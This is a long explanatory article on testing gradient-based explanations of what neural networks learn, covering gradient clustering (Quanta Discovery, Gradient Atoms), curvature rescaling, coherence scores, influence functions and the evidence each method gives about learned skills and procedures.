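# Testing gradient-based explanations of how neural networks learn: baselines, ablations and human judges

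## What a gradient-based explanation of training claims

A gradient-based explanation of training describes what a neural network learned, based on how individual training examples would change its weights. Researchers compute these changes for thousands of examples, look for patterns, and state the patterns in ordinary words, for example, that training taught the model to add or to correct grammar.

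Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular use by training it further. Auditors of fine-tuning want explanations of what the model learned from the data, including behaviour nobody thought to test for. Other researchers want to know when abilities appear during training. For example, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) clusters a model's predictions by how their loss changed over time, finds clusters that match grammatical constructions, and concludes that this method can explain how a model learns different skills.

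### Loss, checkpoints and per-example gradients

A neural network uses its weights to turn an input into an output. The weights are numbers, often millions or billions of them, that training adjusts. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output was on an example. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next in the real text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, 0.9 gives about 0.11, and 1 gives zero. Training makes many small changes to the weights to reduce the average loss. During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at one moment. Researchers can later load any checkpoint and measure what the model could do at that point.

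The easiest way to follow training is to plot average loss over time. A bump in the curve can come from a batch of gibberish in the data, or from the model developing in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out that nobody can tell which by looking at the curve. Gradients give a more detailed view because researchers can compute them for one example at a time.

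The per-example gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that would most quickly lower the model's loss on one training example. It has one entry for every weight. If a model has two weights and the gradient for some example is (3, 4), raising either weight lowers the loss on that example, and the second weight has somewhat more effect. Textbooks define the gradient with the opposite sign, as the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training subtracts it. The choice of sign doesn't matter here because everything below compares gradients with each other. The gradient also depends on the checkpoint. The same example produces a different gradient early and late in training, and a nearly zero one once the model predicts it with near certainty.

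### Why similar gradients suggest a shared skill

The standard way to compare two gradients is cosine similarity. Multiply them entry by entry, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the two lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two gradients runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Three examples, A, B and C, might have gradients (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−4, 3). Each gradient has length 5, so the cosine for each pair is the dot product divided by 25. For A and B the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For A and C the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0. For B and C the dot product is −16 + 9 = −7, so the cosine is −0.28.

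Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, spelled out what these numbers mean for learning. If training moves the weights a small distance along the gradient of one example, the loss on another example changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_2\approx-\varepsilon\,(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two gradients. With a step size of 0.01, a step on A lowers the loss on A by 0.25 and the loss on B by 0.24, although the step made no use of B. The loss on C stays where it was. A step on B, on the other hand, raises the loss on C by 0.07.

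If a weight update that helps example A helps example B almost as much, the two examples may draw on one skill. The word "skill" is vague even in the research literature. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) defines skills, loosely by its own account, as reusable abilities that contribute to predictions across examples. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) were more specific. If a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients for the weights in that module may be large and similar, while those for other weights are small. If it uses different modules, the gradients may not overlap. They therefore used gradient similarity as a proxy for "mechanistic similarity", though they called the proxy crude.

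The intuition is that inputs that use the same module produce similar gradients, but the people who use it infer the converse, that inputs with similar gradients share a module. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) gives this inference some mathematical support. It proves that, in a network that uses each weight only once, two inputs with identical gradients also produce identical useful activity inside the network. But the theorem concerns gradients of the output, while most studies use gradients of the loss. It also requires the gradients to be equal, so it doesn't cover a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nor does it cover transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they apply the same weights at every position in a text.

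The cosine also ignores the size of the gradients. An example with the gradient (0.04, 0.03) has a cosine of 0.96 with A too, yet the step on A lowers its loss by only 0.0024. Another limitation is that the cosine compares two examples, while ordinary training averages the gradients of many examples before it changes the weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that this makes pairwise measures hard to relate to what happens during training. With A, B and C in one batch, the average gradient is about (1, 3.33), and a small step along it lowers the loss on all three, even though a small step on B alone would raise the loss on C.

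### From a pattern to a named skill

Michaud and colleagues based a claim about learning on one such pattern. They took 10,000 next-word predictions that the smallest model in the Pythia family, a set of open language models for research, got right with more than 90 per cent confidence. They computed the gradient for each prediction and used a clustering algorithm to sort the predictions into 400 groups by the angles between their gradients. They then read the groups and found one in which the model was continuing numerical sequences, with many different numbers as the right answer. They named this group as the skill of incrementing a sequence. In their theory, such a skill is a "quantum", an indivisible module that a model either has or has not learned.

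Their clustering assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which they considered unlikely. They also warned that the clusters give examples of skills without showing how any of them works. Later claims are stronger. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) gives groups of fine-tuning documents names such as "simple arithmetic" and "grammar editing" and presents its method as discovering what the dataset teaches a model.

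The chain is the same in both cases. Someone collects gradients, finds a pattern in them, names the pattern after reading some of the examples, and reports the name as something the model learned. It runs together four questions that need different evidence:

1. Is the pattern more than chance would give?
2. Does it depend on what the model learned?
3. Does changing it change the model's behaviour?
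4. Can people who did not choose the name use it correctly?

Comparing results with chance matters because a clustering algorithm set to find 400 groups will return 400 groups from any data, and a person who reads enough of them will find some that look coherent. A single pair of gradients, though, can easily be more similar than chance would predict. Two random directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.1 is far larger than chance would produce.

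Gradients can show a pattern stronger than chance before a network has learned anything. Fort and colleagues found that in a small, untrained image network, a gradient step on one picture of clothing already tended to help with other pictures of the same class. They suspected that crude shared features, such as overall brightness, were responsible. The similarity was real, but it came from the pictures and the design of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts such effects, which are large relative to chance but not relative to a network with random weights, among the field's harder false discoveries. A null run, which repeats the analysis on a model or dataset without the claimed structure, is meant to catch them.

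Even if the pattern depends on learning, the model may not use it to produce an answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that simple classifiers could read the carried 1 in multi-digit addition from the internal activity of Olmo-3, a seven-billion-weight model. Dalton then altered that activity so that the model should behave as though the carry had flipped, using 64 pairs of problems chosen so that exactly one digit of the answer should change. One method produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases for an early version of the model and 12.5 per cent for the final one. Another, which copied activity wholesale from a second problem, never produced it. Although the carry was readable, altering the activity gave almost no control over the answer. The experiment examined activity rather than gradients, and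 Dalton allows that the interventions may have been in the wrong place.

In an early experiment from 2023, researchers trained small three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and recorded the gradient of every example at every step. The weights of one neuron moved sharply when the text contained the word "war". The researchers then switched that neuron off and looked at the cases where the model predicted "war" either with the neuron on or with it off. The prediction changed in 56 per cent of them, so the neuron did affect predictions of "war". But the figures for "film" and "road" were similar, at 57 and 52 per cent, which nobody would expect from the name "war neuron" alone.

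The name therefore needs its own test, because whoever names a group after reading its members has already seen the answers. A fairer test is to give strangers the name and examples they have not seen, and count how often they sort the examples correctly. For instance, a stranger would probably put a word problem about two people's ages in a group called "arithmetic", while the gradients might have picked out only bare sums with numerical answers. Even a name that lets people sort every example correctly may reveal little about the method a model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating those helices. The name "arithmetic" fits that method and the one taught in school equally well.

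### Faithful and understandable explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model learned or computes, whether or not anyone finds it clear. It is understandable if people who did not write it can apply it correctly to new examples. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a similar distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and notes that either can occur without the other. Understandability is a stricter standard than plausibility, because an explanation may convince people even if nobody can apply it.

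An explanation can be understandable without being faithful to the computation it describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its model Claude correctly adds 36 and 59 but, when asked how, describes the school method of carrying the 1. Any reader could use that method on another sum. Inside the model, the researchers found parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. Their tools capture only a fraction of the computation, so this account is incomplete, but it is very different from the method Claude described.

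*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) breaks a model's prediction into contributions, one for each combination of training step, weight and training example, plus a correction for regularisation (a standard pull that keeps weights small). In theory, these terms and the untrained model's output add up exactly to the trained model's prediction. In tests on three small networks, a sufficiently fine calculation reproduced every classification. This is about as faithful as an account of training gets, but a run of 1,000 steps with a million weights and 10,000 examples would yield up to ten trillion contributions for a single output, far too many for anyone to read. Eichin and colleagues make the result readable by summing the contributions over layers or stretches of training, and each sum loses detail.

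Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. If they are right, a panel's agreement that "arithmetic" is a good name for a cluster is evidence only about the name, and evidence about the model has to come from null runs and interventions. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because any simplification loses something, so they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is and on which inputs. There is still no agreed way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a range of indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

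## Grouping training examples by their gradients and naming the groups

Michaud and colleagues called their 2023 procedure Quanta Discovery from Gradients. Rosser's Gradient Atoms, published in March 2026, keeps the naming by hand but changes nearly every other step.

### Clustering single predictions

Quanta Discovery from Gradients works on one next-token prediction at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model that Michaud and colleagues used has 19 million weights outside its embeddings, the tables that translate tokens into numbers and back. They left the embeddings out of the gradients, because the entries for those weights may mostly reflect which tokens went in and came out. They then scaled the gradients of their 10,000 predictions to length 1, measured the angle $\theta$ between each pair (about 50 million pairs), and converted it to a similarity between 0 and 1:

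$$s=1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

In the earlier example, A and B had a cosine of 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees, so their similarity is 0.91. B and C had a cosine of −0.28, so their similarity is 0.41. A and C are at right angles and have a similarity of 0.5, so gradients with nothing in common still count as half similar on this scale.

The last computational step is spectral clustering. It treats the examples as a network in which more similar pairs have stronger links, and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The user chooses the number of groups beforehand, and the method assigns each example to exactly one group. Michaud and colleagues could not know in advance which number to use, so they tried many. Their published examples come from the run with 400 groups.

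Other results in the same paper count against the assumption of one skill per prediction. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. Under their theory, the loss on a token that depends on one skill should drop once, at the size where models acquire that skill. For most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. They had limited the clustering to confident predictions partly because they suspected these were more likely to depend on a single skill. The 400 groups therefore cover the easiest predictions of a very small model.

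They also removed predictions that the model could make by copying, where the same three tokens had appeared earlier in the text. Such predictions are common and might have crowded out other skills, but early experiments had also shown that the method had trouble grouping them together. This trouble casts some doubt on the idea that shared gradients reveal shared modules. Copying is one of the few abilities that researchers have traced to particular components of language models, known as induction heads, so these predictions should share a module if any do.

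Most of the groups contained predictions of a single token. Michaud and colleagues read them and judged that the token usually followed for one coherent reason, although not every group made sense. They did the same with a model trained on simple children's stories and found a group for "time" after "Once upon a", another for the comma after openings such as "One day", and a more interesting one in which the model had to pick a noun that had appeared earlier in the story. But nobody else checked these readings, and predictions of the same word could be grouped together because they share an output, even if the reasons behind them differ.

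The researchers tested the method on an artificial task whose skills they knew. Each input was a string of bits, some of which selected one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. After training a small network, the researchers computed gradients for 10,000 inputs. Inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, which supports the basic intuition. The cluster sizes reflected the subtask frequencies less accurately. The researchers had made these frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1.4, so the tenth most common subtask appeared about 25 times less often than the most common. The clusters gave an exponent of about 1.1, which would make that ratio about 13.

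For the language model, Michaud and colleagues' theory predicted an exponent of 1.08, and they estimated 1.24 from the clusters, which they considered uncertain by at least 0.2. They found the rough agreement encouraging, but it concerns only the sizes of the clusters, which could be right even if the clusters mixed unrelated predictions. They called the method neither very principled nor scalable. Even for this small model, computing the table of similarities took a few hours on a data-centre GPU.

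### From tokens to whole documents

Rosser moved from single tokens to whole training documents, each an instruction with its response. The 5,000 documents come from a general mixture that includes arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, programming, question answering and creative writing. The model is the instruction-following version of Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model with about four billion weights.

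Rosser fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a common way to save memory. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each weight matrix that it adapts. Rosser adapted two matrices in the attention part of each of the model's 34 layers, which gives 136 thin matrices, or modules, with 2.2 million trainable weights in total. The gradients cover only those weights, so they carry no information about how the same documents would have changed the rest of the network.

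Rosser computes the gradients at the fine-tuned weights, so each one shows how further training on a document would change the already fine-tuned model. That change may point in a different direction from the change the document caused during fine-tuning. The gradients may therefore not show what the model learned from the dataset, which is what the method is meant to reveal.

Auditors who want to trace a behaviour to training data must usually name the behaviour first, then score every document against it. Gradient Atoms does not require them to name a behaviour in advance. The analysis took about 25 minutes, including three minutes on eight GPUs to extract the gradients but excluding the curvature estimate described below.

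### Rescaling by curvature

In a few directions in weight space, a tiny step changes the loss much more than a large step does in others. Those few directions are said to have high curvature, and gradients tend to be large along them. Any method that looks for patterns in raw gradients will mostly find those directions, so Rosser rescales the gradients before looking for groups.

The full table of curvature for 2.2 million weights would have nearly five trillion entries. To avoid this, EKFAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each module separately and builds its table from two much smaller ones. This gives each module a list of perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a curvature (eigenvalue) that is roughly the average squared size of the gradients along that direction.

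Rosser keeps the 50 leading directions in each module, measures how far each gradient extends along them, and divides by the square root of the curvature:

$$\hat g=\frac{Q^{\top}g}{\sqrt{\lambda+\epsilon}}$$

Here $Q$ holds the 50 directions, $\lambda$ holds their curvatures, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. This is much like dividing people's heights and weights by their standard deviations before comparing them. With 50 numbers for each of the 136 modules, each document now has 6,800 numbers instead of 2.2 million.

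Rescaling can change which documents count as similar. Suppose two documents have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the curvatures along the two directions are 100 and 1. The raw cosine is 99/101, or 0.98, because the first direction dominates. Dividing each component by the square root of its curvature gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Rosser argues for rescaling on the grounds that a step of a given length then changes the loss by about the same amount in any direction, so the groups should reflect differences in function rather than curvature. The argument is sensible, but the groups still depend partly on the choice to rescale.

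### Splitting gradients into atoms

Clustering puts each example in one group. Rosser uses sparse dictionary learning instead, which lets a document belong to several. The algorithm looks for 500 directions, the atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few atoms comes close to each document's rescaled gradient:

$$\hat g_i\approx\sum_{j=1}^{500}c_{ij}\,d_j$$

The vector $d_j$ is an atom, and $c_{ij}$ is the amount of it in document $i$. A document that asks for corrected sentences in a numbered list might have one atom for grammar and another for numbered lists. Allowing several atoms per document removes the earlier method's problematic assumption that each example involves only one skill.

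A penalty, $\alpha$, keeps most of the amounts at zero. The gradients and atoms all have length 1, so their overlap is at most 1. With a single atom, the algorithm subtracts $\alpha$ from the overlap and drops the atom if nothing is left. At $\alpha=0.1$, an overlap of 0.3 gives an amount of 0.2, and an overlap of 0.05 gives zero.

Rosser tried three values of the penalty. At 0.01, the median atom appeared in about 2,500 documents, half of the dataset, and blended unrelated patterns. At 0.1, it appeared in about 100. At 1.0, every amount was zero because no overlap can exceed 1. Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of atoms with a coherence above 0.5 from three to five, and the number with a coherence above 0.1 from about 20 to 43. Rosser used a penalty of 0.1 for the main results and kept the number of atoms at 500 throughout, so the paper does not show how the list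 would change with a different number of atoms.

Even at 0.1, the average document would use about ten atoms, more than the phrase "a few atoms" suggests. This estimate assumes that the mean number of documents per atom is close to the median of 100, so that 500 atoms have 50,000 uses in total.

### What the coherence score measures

To rank the atoms, Rosser takes the 20 documents that use an atom most strongly and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of them:

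$$\text{coherence}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\cos(g_a,g_b)$$

With $n=20$ there are 190 different pairs, and the sum counts each twice. For the three gradients A, B and C, the coherence would be (0.96 + 0 − 0.28)/3, or about 0.23.

Five of the 500 atoms score above 0.5, and 43 score above 0.1. Those five and some lower-ranked atoms are listed below under the names Rosser gave them.

| Rank | Name | Coherence | Documents using the atom |
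|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short factual Q&A | 0.725 | 139 |
| 2 | Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| 3 | Yes/No/True/False binary classification | 0.647 | 156 |
| 4 | Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| 5 | Multi-category classification and labeling | 0.614 | 176 |
| 9 | Mixed technical (code + translations + set ops) | 0.298 | 49 |
| 18 | Concise direct answers (mixed tasks) | 0.188 | 144 |
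| 31 | Neutral informational answers | 0.137 | 211 |
| 34 | Math word problems | 0.118 | 37 |
| 50 | General knowledge Q&A | 0.084 | 129 |

Coherence is an average over pairs, so very different groups can have the same score. If seven of the 20 documents have identical gradients and the other 13 are unrelated to them and to each other, then 21 of the 190 pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest have a cosine of 0. The coherence is 0.11, which would be enough to join the 43. Twenty documents that all resemble each other slightly would get the same score. Higher scores are less ambiguous, since a coherence of 0.7 would take at least 17 identical gradients out of 20 if the rest were unrelated.

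The score uses the raw gradients, before any rescaling, because Rosser reasons that a group which holds together in the original weight space is unlikely to be an artefact of the projection. But raw cosines bring back the imbalance that the rescaling removed. After rescaling, the two documents with gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) look unrelated, yet they would add 0.98 to the sum if they landed in the same atom. An atom could also pick out a real but small shared component and score close to zero because larger components differ, so a low score is weak evidence that an atom is noise. Rosser does not report a null run, so readers cannot tell how high a score these steps would give to atoms that reflect nothing the model learned.

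The five strongest atoms also cover at most 14 per cent of the dataset. Their document counts add up to 705 out of 5,000, and the coverage is lower if some documents use more than one of these atoms. Rosser describes most of the 500 atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures, and acknowledges that the projection to 6,800 dimensions loses information and that 5,000 documents may be too few to reveal rare behaviours. The last limitation is serious for auditing, because an auditor may be looking for a rare behaviour.

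### Task types or topics

Rosser interprets the table as showing that atoms capture task types rather than topics. On this reading, questions about history and chemistry share an atom if both call for a one-word fact, but a request for a one-word fact about chemistry and a request for an essay about chemistry do not. The gradients would then be organised by how the model answers. Rosser connects this to the claim by Ruis and colleagues that models draw on procedural knowledge from their training data.

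The names fit this explanation, since almost all of the 50 describe a task, such as summarising, drafting an email or finding a synonym, and hardly any mention a subject. But the dataset is a collection of instructions chosen to cover many kinds of task, and Rosser acknowledges that such data will tend to produce task types. A mixture of news reports and medical articles might give a different result. The paper also doesn't report how many topics appear within each atom. To test whether task or topic better explains the atoms, someone would have to label the documents by both and see which labels better predict the atoms that a document uses.

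A task type is also different from a procedure. Four of the named atoms involve calculation: simple arithmetic, multi-step arithmetic with unit conversions, word problems, and a mixed group of numerical problems such as greatest common factors. If solving a word problem requires multiplying 12 by 4, the model presumably has to do the same multiplication as when it is given 12 × 4 directly. One would expect both documents to use the arithmetic atom, and the word problem to use others as well. They may, since the dictionary allows it, but Rosser does not report how much the atoms' documents overlap. If they don't overlap, the atoms look more like kinds of exercise than ways of calculating.

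Grammar correction recurs at ranks 2, 17 and 36, with the later two described as covering short sentences and casual sentences, and code generation appears five times. Rosser suggests that the dictionary finds skills at several levels of detail. Alternatively, an algorithm set to produce 500 atoms may keep splitting a common kind of document until it reaches that number. Runs with different numbers of atoms would help to distinguish these explanations, because a real division between short and casual sentences should still appear with 400 atoms.

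### How the atoms got their names

Someone named each of the 50 most coherent atoms by reading the 20 documents that used it most and writing a description. That person only needed to find one description that fitted the whole group. The other 450 atoms have no names. Rosser reports no blind raters, who would judge the documents without knowing which atom they came from or what it was named.

Under those conditions, a name can fit the 20 documents it is based on and still not fit the rest. The factual-questions atom appears in 139 documents, and its name, "Short factual Q&A", is based on the 20 where the atom is strongest. The paper does not report whether the name also describes the other 119, though a reader could check this in an afternoon.

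Some of the names would be easy to test. A poem or a cover letter in the "Simple arithmetic" group would count against that name, and "Grammar and sentence editing" could be tested the same way. "Mixed technical" is much harder to test because its description, "code + translations + set ops", is close to a list of what the reader found. It gives no reason for grouping translations with set operations, and no way to tell whether a chemistry question would count as technical. This atom ranks ninth, so fairly high coherence did not guarantee a usable name. "Concise direct answers (mixed tasks)" is too broad, because a large part of any instruction dataset would fit it.

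The names also overlap. A document with a question about the capital of Peru and the answer "Lima" could fit under "Short factual Q&A", "Single-entity factual answers", "Concise direct answers" or "General knowledge Q&A". The dictionary allows a document to use all four atoms, so overlap is not a fault in the dictionary itself. But a person who has only the names could not tell which of the four atoms this document uses. If the atoms differ systematically, the names don't describe the difference.

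The names have so far been checked only by the reading that produced them, though they may still be right. Five groups have average cosines above 0.6, which is striking in a space of 2.2 million dimensions, and their descriptions are plausible. Rosser also reports that adding atoms to the model's weights can change its behaviour, for instance how often it writes bulleted lists.

### What related studies used as ground truth

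Rosser cites three other papers as sharing the idea that similar gradients reflect similar functions. Each compared its results with something outside the gradients, but none compared them with a set of known procedures.

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) studied image generators using gradients with respect to the text prompt rather than the weights. They generated pairs of images from one prompt, computed how the prompt's internal representation would have to change to turn one image into the other, and extracted common directions from 10,000 such gradients. They examined the range of images a trained model can produce, so their results provide little evidence about training.

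Skierś and colleagues have unusually good ground truth, though. They trained a small model on pictures of single shapes and chose what could vary: only colour for squares, colour and size for triangles, and colour, size and position for circles. The method recovered between 94 and 97 per cent of the true space of variation for each shape, but for circles only 73 per cent of what it found lay in that space. Because the test scored the space as a whole, a direction that mixes redness with size would score as well as one for size alone, so the result does not show that single directions match single attributes. In large image models, where the truth is unknown, the researchers compared their directions with random ones of equal length and found that theirs changed the pictures about three times as much. They also asked 40 people to judge the images for usefulness, diversity and creativity, but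 not to judge names for the directions. The researchers concede that some directions may have no clear interpretation.

In *GradientSpace* (2025), Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues describe identifying latent "skills", but they had no labels for skills. They clustered fine-tuning examples by gradient, trained a separate LoRA adapter on each cluster, and measured whether the system answered more questions correctly. On a mixture of finance, stories, code and mathematics, a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model reached 59.1 per cent with gradient clusters, compared with 53.3 per cent with clusters based on the meaning of the text, 48.1 per cent with a single adapter for all the data, and 38.3 per cent with random clusters. The result for random clusters shows that splitting the data does not help in itself. The comparison with text clusters is less clean, because the text method used five clusters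 while the gradient method used seven on this mixture.

Sridharan and colleagues described each cluster by listing its most characteristic words. They conclude that the clusters follow functional roles, and some do cut across the four sources, such as one that combines "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate". Others look like topics, such as one with "stock", "market", "tax" and "loan" and another with "little", "girl", "mom" and "Lily". Word lists naturally emphasize subject matter, and readers looking for tasks tend to find them, so neither description establishes what the examples in a cluster have in common.

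Their paper also reports that, in 500 pairs of sentences, similarity of meaning was a poor guide to similarity of gradients, which suggests that gradients carry different information. But when they built a router to match each new question to an adapter, a frozen text encoder with one trained layer on top chose correctly 99.4 per cent of the time. Comparing the question with the average text of each cluster worked 95.1 per cent of the time. Both results may hold because whole clusters can be easy to recognise from their text even if individual pairs differ. Still, if the text alone nearly determines the cluster, it is harder to argue that the gradients have revealed something about learning that the text did not.

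The most impressive figure is an F1 score of 98.7 per cent, reported by Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*. Rosser cites it as confirmation that gradient clustering reliably recovers functional groupings. An F1 score combines how many members of a group the method finds with how many of its assignments are right. Here the groups were solutions to mathematical problems written by two different language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and the clusters recovered which model had written each solution. The two models may well solve problems by different methods, but they also differ in phrasing, layout and length, and any of these could separate their gradients. The score therefore shows that gradients can identify which model wrote a solution almost perfectly, but not that they can identify the procedure it used.

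Wu and colleagues also clustered a mathematical dataset with no known groups, and trained a model to answer in the style of whichever cluster it was given. Spreading several attempts at a problem across the clusters raised the chance that at least one was correct by up to 10 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that the clusters are useful, but not what the examples in each have in common. In another of the paper's experiments, on a number puzzle called Countdown, dividing the training data at random sometimes improved results too, but never more than dividing it by search method.

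Countdown would have suited the question about procedures better. The player combines four numbers to reach a target, and the training solutions came from two search algorithms. Depth-first search follows one line of calculation as far as it can before trying another, while breadth-first search advances many lines together. Each solution was therefore labeled with the procedure that produced it, and the problems were all of the same kind. However, Wu and colleagues tested gradient clustering on the two language models' solutions.

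## Influence scores and the claim of procedural knowledge

Rosser took the word "procedural" from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). In that paper, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used gradients for a different purpose, ranking training documents by how much each one had helped a model produce a particular answer. They then compared the top documents for questions that need a calculation with those for questions that need a fact.

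### Estimating the effect of one document

The obvious way to find out what a document contributed is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the result from the trained model alone. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive the estimate by supposing that training has brought the weights to the lowest point of the average loss. If one document counts slightly less in that average, the lowest point moves a little, and the loss on the query (the question and answer under study) changes with it. The influence score is

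$$I(z,q)=g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient for the training document, $g_q$ is the gradient for the query, and $H$ is the full table of curvature, called the Hessian. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the query's loss after retraining without the document. A positive score therefore means that the document helped. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the formula, which reverses the meaning.

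The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The document's gradient gives the direction in which that document pushes the weights. Multiplying by the inverse of the curvature converts this push into a change in the weights. The document hardly moves the weights in directions of high curvature, where the rest of the data holds them in place, but moves them further where curvature is low. Multiplying by the query's gradient then converts the change in the weights into a change in the query's loss.

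If the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the earlier gradients A (3, 4), B (4, 3) and C (−4, 3) give A an influence of 12/10 + 12 = 13.2 on B and −12/10 + 12 = 10.8 on C. With 1,000 training examples, removing A would raise the loss on B by about 0.013 and on C by about 0.011. The dot product of A and C is zero, so gradient similarity alone would suggest that A has no influence on C. Curvature changes the result because removing A moves the weights almost entirely along the second direction, where B and C have the same gradient.

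Gradient Atoms divides each gradient by the square root of the curvature, so the dot product of two rescaled gradients is an approximate influence score.

The derivation makes assumptions that neural networks usually violate. Training normally stops before the lowest point of the loss, and the curvature in some directions may be zero or negative, which makes the formula fail. Researchers therefore use an approximate table with no negative curvatures and add a small constant to every curvature. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that these changes move the estimate away from the effect of removing one document. That effect also varies with the randomness of retraining, and it can miss what a group of documents does together.

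### The models, documents and questions

Ruis and colleagues studied two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, both trained on the same data. Ranking documents for a single query over the whole pretraining set would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so the researchers sampled six documents from every training batch. This gave them 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

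Each model answered 40 reasoning questions and 40 factual ones. Twenty of the reasoning questions were the same for both models and asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. The researchers chose kinds of reasoning problem that the model got right at least 80 per cent of the time. For the factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, they made sure each model got half right and half wrong.

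They used EK-FAC, the curvature approximation that Rosser later used, to compute influence on the whole answer, including the written steps. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each score by the model's total loss on the answer, measured in nats. For example, a score of 0.5 on an answer with a total loss of 10 nats becomes 0.05 per nat.

The calculation covers only the feed-forward layers and treats attention, the part of the network that moves information between positions in the text, as fixed. This is a serious omission for a study of reasoning, since some earlier research traces certain forms of reasoning to attention. The scores also cover different weights from Rosser's gradients, which came only from attention matrices.

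### What the rankings had in common

For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million documents. A correlation near 1 means that the same documents help with both questions, in about the same proportions. The average correlation was 0.32 for slope questions in the smaller model. For factual questions, it was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one. The sizes of the correlations are more informative than their statistical significance, which the researchers stress, because with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.003 would pass the threshold they quote.

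As an example of shared influence, a page of solved exercises on the order of operations ranked among the top 10 documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. A list of trivia questions, including one about the tallest mountain, ranked in the top 10 for 4 of the 40 factual questions and contained the answers to at least two of them.

The researchers also searched the top 500 documents for the answers to the questions. They found answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. They found answers to only two reasoning questions for the smaller model, each pieced together from separate documents, and to none for the larger one.

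This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the sample contained hardly any complete answers to the reasoning questions. A search beyond the top 500 found single steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a complete answer for only one. For slopes and linear equations, it found only three steps. The gap is also narrower among documents that contained an answer or a step. For the smaller model, 35 of 73 documents with a factual answer ranked in the top 0.02 per cent, compared with 9 of 43 documents with a reasoning step. For the larger model, the figures were 15 of 17 and 4 of 7. The arithmetic results do suggest that the smaller model was not simply looking up the sums, but the slope and equation results provide little evidence either way.

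Individual documents also had less influence per nat on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and the amount varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason. Influence was still slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts. It fell with rank roughly as a power law, and for questions that the larger model got right the exponent was −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts, so the document ranked 100th would have about 19 per cent of the top document's influence for reasoning and 23 per cent for facts. For the slope question with the steepest decline, the most influential document was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. The difference between reasoning and facts is small, and the researchers suspect that it may be noise.

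### Procedure or layout

The argument for procedural knowledge starts from the slope questions, which all need the same method but use different numbers. If the same documents help with all of them, those documents presumably contribute the method. In support of this, Ruis and colleagues found explanations of how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or code, among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one.

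But besides sharing a method, the slope questions use the same sentence with different coordinates, and the models often answer in the same layout, with the same formula and closing line. A document could help with all of them by making that notation or layout more likely.

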